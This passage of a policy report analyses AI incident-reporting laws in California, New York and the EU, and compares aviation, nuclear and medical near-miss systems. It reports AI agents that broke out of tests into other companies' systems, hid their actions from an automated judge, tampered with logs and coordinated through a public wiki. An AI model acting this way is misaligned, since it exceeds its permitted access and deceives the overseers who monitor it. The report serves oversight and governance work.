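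Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

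Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little to apply to until the duties for those systems begin. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, expected the Commission's guidelines on the article to take effect in August 2026. But the National Law Review reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

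| Law | First report due | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
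| EU, Article 55 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, Article 73 (delayed) | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | Depends partly on national rules |

### The United Kingdom, China and the US federal government

Neither the UK nor China seems to have a general reporting duty aimed at frontier developers, though developers in both countries may have to report under older kinds of law. A British company must normally tell the data protection regulator about a serious leak of personal data within 72 hours, and Chinese network operators must report major cybersecurity incidents within hours. These duties depend on what happened to the data or the network, not on how an AI system behaved. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November 2026 survey of 24 countries, found that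 fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Similarly, no US federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to a September Reuters explainer carried by CNA. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule applies to Google and Meta but not to privately held developers, and investors may not care about an event that safety researchers would find alarming. All fifty states also require notice when certain personal data leaks, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported rogue attacks exposed none.

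### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's production systems, which is close to what people usually imagine when they worry about loss of control. Yet it isn't easy to find a clause in SB 53 that covers this incident. The first kind of incident in the law requires the theft of a frontier model's weights to result in injury, which didn't happen here. The second has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the harm was nowhere near that. The third looks closest at first, since OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense, but it requires death or bodily injury.

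The deception clause is harder to dismiss. METR and Redwood's investigators found that some agents had disguised their actions from an automated judge that they believed would read their transcripts. If that judge counts as part of OpenAI's monitoring, this looks like deception of the developer. The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. To be reportable, the deception must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law gives no way to measure this, and the investigators described all the examples as small. A company could reasonably conclude that the deception didn't meet this requirement, though I doubt every safety researcher would agree.

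A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. This was sixteen days before the investigators published their evidence of deception. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't settle how the deception clause applies.

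At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. When no reports arrive, officials cannot easily tell whether there were no qualifying incidents or companies interpreted the definition in their own favor.

The result would have been the same in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. New York's "reasonable belief" rule could have made a report due sooner, but it would not have made the breach reportable.

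The breach caused no deaths and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so it does not meet those EU criteria for reporting. One could argue that it infringed fundamental rights, because the agents used individual users' credentials and data protection is a fundamental right in EU law. This argument seems weak without evidence that the agents exposed much personal data. The argument that the breach caused serious harm to property is a little stronger, since someone had to clean up compromised systems, but much depends on how a court would interpret "serious".

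Of these texts, only the Code of Practice plainly covers the event, with its five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission's guidance also counts such breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that it isn't binding. OpenAI had therefore promised to report an event that the Act itself may not have required it to report.

### The AI Office's investigation

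The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. If so, OpenAI informed the Commission within about a day of learning that its agents were responsible, faster than any of the deadlines above except California's 24 hours. OpenAI also filed a report about the German wiki that agents had used as a message board. In September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that officials were examining the report but would not say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

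The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, sent to developers that the Commission did not name, covered the safety and security of models, external evaluations and monitoring. In mid-October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, supported by a panel of scientific experts. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes requests on the same three subjects, so some or all of these may be the August requests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing a Euronews report, says the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

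Calling this an "investigation" may overstate what has happened. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary tool used before formal compliance proceedings. Hardwareluxx reported in October that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still treated it as an open question whether OpenAI had to report. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office could next evaluate the models itself.

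Apart from relying on the definition of harm, the companies could also argue that the Act exempts these incidents because they happened before the models reached the market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development at that stage, though not testing in real-world conditions, and some legal experts conclude that it therefore didn't apply. A Commission official told Euronews that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, which he thought had happened with Hugging Face.

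The official's reading makes practical sense, since it would be strange if a developer could avoid the Act by pointing out that the agent that attacked an outside company was only supposed to be taking a test. But under this reading, the same agent would fall outside the Act if it tried to escape the test environment and failed, so a developer could not know at the start of an incident whether the rules applied. The exemption also seems weaker when a developer tests a model it already sells. A court may have to decide these questions.

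In the meantime, the AI Office's power to demand information may be more useful than the duty to report. In The Next Web, Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin says that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own". So the office can press for details without first settling what counts as a serious incident. But it has to know roughly what to ask about. It could send questions about Hugging Face because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the incident publicly.

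### Why near misses and tests mostly fall outside

Near misses escape because these duties mostly apply only after harm has occurred. California's deception clause is the one real exception, but it applies only if a developer concludes that its own model has become materially more dangerous.

California's SB 53 can cover incidents during training and internal testing. Only its deception clause is limited to events outside an evaluation, although Mission Local describes that limit as applying to the incidents the law covers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development, and the reporting form has a question about internal use. If an agent in training caused someone's death, the developer would have to report it. Test incidents in California usually escape the reporting requirement because they are harmless, while in the EU even harmful ones may escape because testing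 before release is exempt.

Under SB 53, only the developer has to report incidents involving its models. An outside lab testing a model would normally see the logs first, but it has no duty to report unless it is also a frontier developer. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

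*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) extends this criticism to most agents in use. New York's law selects models by the resources used to train them, but the danger from an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. A developer that publishes a model's weights also cannot observe what other people's copies do. Matias and Zhang would therefore spread reporting across the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a system. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

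Some harms result from many steps, each too small to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues complain that the draft guidelines for Article 73 are written as if every incident involved one system and one occurrence. Their example is an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked hackers divided the work into innocuous-looking tasks for Claude. No single task would clearly have been reportable. The same problem might arise when hundreds of agents cooperate and each does little by itself.

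Finally, deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident don't require it to look for incidents. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 evaluation runs. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum effort. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some parties an incentive to avoid reporting. Not searching old transcripts is one fairly safe way to do that.

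Reports from outsiders can fill only some of the gap. In California, anyone can submit a report. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a provider, and another for companies that build on a provider's models. But the public complaints tool doesn't cover the obligations of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security. The researchers who discovered the German wiki would have had no obvious form for reporting it.

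### Proposals for lower thresholds and shorter deadlines

Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed it, has since called for strengthening SB 53.

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to consult experts and recommend changes within two months. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the topics include updating the definition of critical safety incidents to cover loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) similarly describes the aim as covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

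The resulting report came out on 18 November. Its four expert advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state:

- expand incident reporting;
- set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
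- gain the power to order an emergency shutdown;
- gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and that whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. SB 53 now protects only employees whose job deals with the risk of critical safety incidents.

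The definition of a reportable incident matters much more than the deadline. If California had a 48-hour deadline but kept its current definition, it would still have received no report that its officials consider mandatory. If the new definition had covered all the cases, the shorter deadline would have brought notice about four weeks earlier in the Medicare case and seven days earlier in the Philadelphia case, where Anthropic gave notice nine days after discovering the incident. It would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly within a day of finding out.

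Reports written in 48 hours will also contain more mistakes. This is tolerable if everyone treats the reports as provisional and the developer has to correct them, but SB 53 allows developers to amend reports without requiring it. A duty to file a fuller second report would be worth adding.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". Anthropic has welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation, but this doesn't imply that it supports a 48-hour deadline.

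A bill pending in Congress would require companies to report dangerous model behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to CNA. This would be a large change because companies would have to report what a model tried to do even if nobody was hurt. A separate Senate proposal would impose a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. It might produce useful documents, but it would not create an incident-reporting system. Both proposals seem unlikely to pass because President Trump has rejected calls for new regulation.

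### What regulators must pass on

Even a good report helps other developers only if someone shares its lessons with them. SB 53 permits the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The permitted recipients don't include other developers, other states or foreign regulators, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

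From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information for the legislature and the governor. This is the closest California comes to requiring that lessons be shared, but it falls well short. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, which could easily include the flaw that other companies need to fix. Because there are so few frontier developers, it will also be hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing whose it was. If officials maintain that the events of 2026 fell below the threshold, the first report may contain very little.

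SB 53 could divide the evidence further. The office may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards, and a developer that follows it is treated as complying with California's reporting rule, even if the federal standard doesn't require any report to California. This spares companies duplicate paperwork, but the state would have to rely on federal officials to share what they received.

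EU law gives regulators a narrow duty to share incident information. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, so reports from different countries should eventually reach one place. The Act allows but doesn't require the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements. It also doesn't appear to require the AI Office to tell one developer what it has learned from another's report under Article 55. If OpenAI had reported its May warnings to both California and Brussels, neither office would have had to alert Anthropic.

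## How do aviation, nuclear power and medicine share near misses, and does it work?

American aviation had a similar gap until the 1970s. In October 1974 an airliner's crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the agency has run since April 1976.

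Nuclear operators, hospitals and carmakers report incidents under quite different arrangements from aviation's voluntary systems, and some of these arrangements suit frontier AI developers better. Advocates of AI incident reporting often propose copying the aviation systems, of which the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has the best reputation.

### From a pilot's report to an alert

Suppose a pilot at Los Angeles airport nearly taxis onto closed pavement because she can't make out the painted markings in heavy rain. She may have broken a rule, and perhaps nobody else noticed. She reports the incident to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and could punish her. The FAA chose this arrangement because it expected its enforcement role to discourage reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

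NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If the captain and the first officer both filed reports, the analysts combine them into one record. An analyst may call the pilot to clarify something. NASA then cuts off the strip of the form with her name and contact details and returns it to her with a time stamp. It removes anything else that could identify her, enters the coded record in a public database if the report merited full analysis, and destroys the original.

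If a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts whoever could fix it, but it can't order them to act. In 2023 it sent a notice about markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met standards but that it would enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. By April 2026 NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280 reports.

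The pilot gets two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) spells out. First, the FAA will not ask NASA for her report, and will not use it or anything derived from it in an enforcement action. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else, such as a controller, it can still investigate and find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if:

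- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

She loses the protection, including her anonymity, if the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA leaves her name on these reports. It sends accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. For other reports, NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so she has to keep her own proof of filing. She also seems to lose the waiver for the next five years after a finding of violation, even one without a penalty. A separate programme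 covers air traffic controllers.

The FAA can still investigate and record a violation. It waives only the penalty, and only for honest mistakes. This limited waiver has been enough to attract reports, though immunity isn't the only motive. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in 2018 that about 42% of ASRS reports had nothing to do with infractions.

### Nuclear power's public and private channels

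American nuclear plants report some events because the law requires it and others because their peers expect it. Long-standing Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require operators to notify the agency of urgent events within hours and follow up with a written report, normally within 60 days. The rules cover conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if the system wasn't needed at the time, so many near misses must be reported. The reports are generally public, and the NRC uses them to estimate how close an event came to damaging a reactor core.

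The private channel runs through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO collects reports of events from plants, decides which events matter to the whole industry and writes those up for its members. In the early 1980s the NRC endorsed this work because it would spare each plant from employing a large staff to sift raw data from the whole industry. INPO also sends teams to evaluate each plant. The utility has to answer each finding that calls for improvement in writing, and the next team follows up on those answers. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after Chernobyl, does similar work internationally.

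INPO shares some of this with the regulator. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO provides for regular calls in which INPO says which events it has judged significant, and INPO gives the NRC its finished write-ups. The NRC treats these as confidential commercial documents and does not publish them. It has less access to the plant evaluations. Inspectors may read a plant's report on site, and NRC managers may read the reports at INPO's offices in Atlanta. The NRC generally leaves INPO to get problems corrected, and steps in only over significant safety problems that it has no other reasonable way to address.

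The agreement also covers exposure data, such as hours of operation, which incident databases often lack. For reactors that no longer file their own monthly reports, INPO sends the NRC quarterly figures that include each reactor's operating hours and shutdowns. The NRC can use these figures without restriction, and it also has access to an INPO database on equipment reliability. An analyst can therefore calculate failures per hour of operation, which is impossible with ASRS reports alone.

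A member of Congress raised the concern that the NRC would rely on INPO, an industry group, and stop looking for problems itself. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, took up that concern in 1991. As a small safeguard, the agreement bars the NRC from skipping a warning to the industry solely because INPO has already issued one. Another drawback is that INPO's plant evaluations are secret, so people who live near a plant can't read them.

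### Devices, hospitals and cars

Medicine has a similar split. Medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The FDA puts most of these reports in a public database. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the agency's central system are ones that device manufacturers were legally required to file.

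Hospitals can report separately to Patient Safety Organizations, which Congress authorised in 2005. These bodies collect reports from many hospitals, look for patterns and send back advice. The law makes the reports privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain them. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical records, even if the hospital sends the organisation a copy. It may encourage reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded their reports from discovery in court, though the survey didn't measure whether they actually did so.

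A nurse who stops a hospital's software from sending a sick patient home could use this protected route. If the software counts as a medical device and its maker hears of the fault, the maker may also have to report it to the FDA, even though the patient was unharmed. The near miss would then enter two systems. The hospital could explain candidly in its report why the nurse almost missed the error, and the regulator could use the maker's report to demand a fix.

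Automated vehicles have only compulsory reporting. Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Because of this window, a company must still report a qualifying crash if the car handed control back to a human just before impact. NHTSA has since amended the deadlines and thresholds. The order does not cover near misses, and it was not designed to collect mileage, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

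### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices:

1. whether it aims at learning or at holding someone accountable;
2. who sends reports and who receives them;
3. whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights;
4. how near to harm an event must come;
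5. whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
6. whether reporters are named, known only to the recipient, or anonymous;
7. what the recipient does afterwards, which may be sharing, publication, an audit or enforcement.

The systems above differ on most of these.

| System | Who reports to whom | Compulsory? | Near misses? | Who can read the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individuals to NASA | No | Yes | The public, without names |
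| NRC event reports | Plant operators to their regulator | Yes | Some | Mostly the public |
| INPO | Operators to their own institute | By membership, not law | Yes | Members; the NRC in part |
| FDA device reports | Mainly manufacturers to their regulator | Yes | Malfunctions that would be dangerous if repeated | The public, with some redactions |
| Patient Safety Organizations | Hospitals and clinicians to a protected body | No | Yes | The organisation and the provider |
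| NHTSA crash reports | Companies to their regulator | Yes | No | The public, with some redactions |

Wei and Heim find that few systems manage to pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals need opposite designs. A reporter who expects a fine will say as little as possible. They suggest that AI may need several systems, each with one goal. In most of the industries, compulsory reports go to a regulator and concern serious harm. People mostly report near misses voluntarily, and safety researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim too favour a quick first report and a fuller one later.

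They also recommend taking reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Pesticide reports come from farm workers, poison centres, doctors and laboratories, among others, because no single party sees the whole chain from spraying to illness. But adding systems causes problems if nobody connects them. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

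Vague thresholds are another recurring problem. When NHTSA's rules on safety defects were unclear about which documents companies had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same issues NHTSA had identified. AI developers may likewise interpret a threshold such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" narrowly.

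Rail is the most discouraging case. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS closely and had NASA run the new system, yet only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. So companies have to believe they will get something in return for taking part, even when the system is independent and confidential.

Wei and Heim compare the designs of reporting systems but do not measure whether reporting is worthwhile. Their cases are all American, and they chose industries with well-established reporting, so their sample would leave out any industry that tried reporting and gave up.

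### Do these systems prevent accidents?

Nobody knows how many accidents ASRS has prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". NASA does credit the system with contributing considerably to the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bans non-essential talk and tasks during critical phases of flight, and with a part in the origins of collision-warning equipment. Smaller fixes, such as the repainted X in Los Angeles, are easier to trace. In another case, a report showed that two official charts gave different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon, and the FAA arranged a correction. Fifty years of such corrections very likely prevented some accidents, though this is inferred from plausibility.

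Trends in accident rates can't show whether sharing near misses works, because so much else changed at the same time. The NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports consistent improvement at American plants over 20 years. Even the NEI, which represents the industry, credits several causes: the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO, and rules that concentrate on the largest risks. INPO also does much more than circulate reports. Aviation has the same problem, since training, aircraft and air traffic control all improved while the reports were coming in.

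The best numbers in Wei and Heim's review come from mandatory reporting of data breaches. A 2023 study by Kesari found that when states made companies report breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. This is decent evidence that a reporting duty can reduce harm and that its exact wording matters. But companies may have improved their security because they feared having to report breaches, rather than because they learned from the reports, so the study doesn't show whether confidential sharing of near misses works.

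Safety researchers are drawn to near misses because there are so many of them. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. But these counts come mostly from voluntary reports, so they depend on how willing people are to report. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at the start and now usually gets more than 10,000, though flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. Its annual total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, surely because there were fewer flights during the pandemic rather than because pilots suddenly flew more safely.

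The operators of these systems are fairly frank about the limits of their data. The FAA warns that nobody investigates ASRS reports or verifies their accuracy outside the alert process. ACSF (2026), which publishes safety reviews of reports from business aviation, concludes that its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed.

How much goes unreported depends on the kind of event. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which are easy to notice and don't embarrass anyone. Near misses between aircraft are reported less fully, as was shown when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people on board.

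In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) gave Congress the board's analysis of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near DCA. One voluntary programme held 85 pilot reports of them from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 1.5 a month. Position data showed helicopters and airplanes coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically an average of 390 times a month, so pilots filed one report for every 260 encounters. On a stricter measure, helicopters on two local routes came within 500 feet of an airplane 5.6 times a month, which gives roughly one report for every four encounters. The periods don't match exactly, and other reporting systems held further reports. Still, the estimate of under-reporting ranges from about 75% to over 99%, depending on how a near miss is defined.

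More reports might not have saved anyone in the midair collision near Washington, because existing reports already described several of the problems investigators later found: complicated airspace, poor radio communication, helicopters flying above their recommended altitudes, and one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes. Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that a working group formed after a 2013 near miss in the same location had also made a recommendation. The FAA did not use some of the position data to check safety until after the crash. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to regularly review the available data as part of the probable cause, and poor data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing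 factor.

This happened in aviation, the industry that everyone else is supposed to copy. The collision is strong evidence that collecting reports achieves little unless a particular person has the job of analysing them and someone with authority has to respond. It doesn't show that aviation reporting is useless, because we rarely hear about the warnings that somebody did act on.

### Which features suit frontier AI?

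ASRS protects pilots partly because there are so many of them that a report is hard to trace to any one person. There are too few frontier developers for that to work. INPO is a better model here because it relies on limiting who reads a report. It also had to persuade a fairly small group of companies to reveal their mistakes to one another. According to the NRC, they agreed because they recognised that one utility's actions affect all of them. The same may be becoming true of frontier developers. The European investigation that followed the July breach covers Anthropic as well as OpenAI, although Anthropic had incidents of its own.

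The comparison is weaker on competition. American utilities mostly serve their own regions, so one that reports a faulty valve doesn't lose customers to the others. An AI developer that reports an incident might lose customers to its competitors, and the report could also reveal what it is training. Wei and Heim add that developers have been reluctant to share even basic technical information. They also point out that some of the FAA's voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which AI companies almost entirely lack, and that a regulator too close to the industry could be captured by it. I expect developers to share lessons about containment sooner than anything about training methods.

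INPO lets companies that design plants, supply fuel or provide engineering services take part alongside the operators, as the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes. AI should copy this feature with little change. Anthropic's agents reached the internet through a third party's faulty test environment, and a pool limited to developers would have left out that third party, the company best placed to fix the problem for everyone.

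Voluntary reporting also assumes that someone noticed the event. A pilot who nearly hits a helicopter usually knows it, whereas a developer may run thousands of agents with nobody watching any one of them. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. For events like these, automatically searching the logs for actions that meet an agreed definition, much as radar tracks aircraft, is more useful than voluntary reports. After the Washington collision, the NTSB made a similar recommendation, asking the FAA for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of them. NHTSA's 30-second rule is cruder, but it also depends on a fact about the system rather than anyone's opinion of the danger.

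Staff reports would still be useful. Logs can show that an agent left its test environment, but they may not show that an engineer had raised the problem a month earlier and been ignored. Agents can also tamper with logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

The NTSB also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near miss while the relevant data still exist. This would work well for AI incidents too. Library and Archives Canada heard about the attacks on its website about four months after they happened, by which time an ordinary organisation may well have deleted its server records.

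Rapid change in AI models limits some uses of pooled data more than others. INPO's equipment database is valuable because plants run similar pumps and valves for decades, so each year of operation improves the failure-rate estimates. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and a failure rate measured on the old model may be a poor guide to the new one. Lessons about what surrounds the model should last longer, because an impossible task or a poorly isolated test network can cause trouble with the next model too. A pool would therefore have to record the model version for each event, and its users should be wary of adding up counts across model generations.

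AI reports can also be dangerous to publish. NASA can put a report of a misread chart in a public database because it wouldn't help anyone crash an airplane. An exact account of how an agent got past a safeguard could help an attacker, or another agent that finds it online. Wei and Heim note that safety hazards are usually shared widely and security flaws more carefully, but a single report of an AI breakout may contain both. Such reports probably need two versions, as in the nuclear industry, where a public NRC notice can accompany a confidential INPO write-up. The public version could include a warning that agents had escaped through a shared software server and that other developers should check theirs. The details would go only to people who could fix the flaw.

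For compulsory reports, the FDA's test for malfunctions looks more promising than California's casualty threshold, because it depends on what would probably happen if the same failure occurred again. Under that test, a developer would have to report an agent that got into a hospital's drug-dosing system but changed nothing. The test would still need adapting, since a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would probably not kill or injure anyone either. A legislature could add serious compromise of another organisation's systems to the outcomes that must be reported. Developers would still decide whether their own incidents met the test, as device makers do, so officials would need the power to check those decisions.

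The incentive ASRS offers reporters is the hardest part of it to transfer to AI. The FAA's waiver protects an individual from one regulator's penalties, which gives a pilot who fears for her certificate good reason to report. A frontier developer may worry more about lawsuits, customers and rivals than about a fine, and a waiver like the FAA's wouldn't help with any of those.

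## How do developers share voluntarily, and what would make them candid?

Frontier developers can already voluntarily send evidence of their failures to one another and to the US government. These channels are new, and officials are still designing some of them. How much a company will disclose depends largely on the consequences it expects from a candid report, and in late 2026 it has reason to expect serious ones.

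### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information about frontier AI. The six members are piloting it among themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, anything they share must belong to one of three categories:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards);
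- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or autonomy.

Recipients may use the information for only nine purposes: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, improving monitoring, and looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems. If Anthropic described a weakness in Claude, Google could test Gemini for the same weakness but could not use the description in a sales pitch.

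This restriction should make members more willing to talk. It probably also helps them comply with antitrust law, which can forbid rivals to exchange information in ways that weaken competition. The Forum says it built "legal and technical architecture" to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it doesn't explain how this works.

The three categories are mostly built around an attacker or a dangerous ability. An agent that broke out of a test by itself would fit best under autonomy. It is less clear where a developer would report a badly isolated test network, or an impossible task that led agents to look for a way out, although other developers could use these lessons more easily than most. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that teams building fixes for a particular risk receive information they can act on. Its brief describing the scope is dated 12 May 2026, four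 days after an OpenAI agent first tried to break through to the internet. A fourth category for containment failures would be an obvious amendment now.

The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and says that shared information has led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms and helped produce practical resources against misuse. The brief gives no examples or counts, and nobody independent has verified the claim. The incidents of 2026 don't show whether the sharing works either. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, and both ran tests that turned out to have a route to the internet. But the people leading OpenAI's incident response did not know about the agents' message board until it was too late, so they could hardly have warned anyone through the Forum.

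The Forum hopes to include other frontier companies and is exploring how to share with governments. For now, the pilot leaves out several organisations that had useful evidence this year, including Trajectory Labs, whose tests sent agents against Epoch AI's website.

### The federal channels

Developers can also share information with the government under voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Once a developer has made the reports that the law requires, the agencies want it to send further information about control incidents and near misses to two federal centres, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. National Law Review notes that these reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, rather than only on which systems it compromised.

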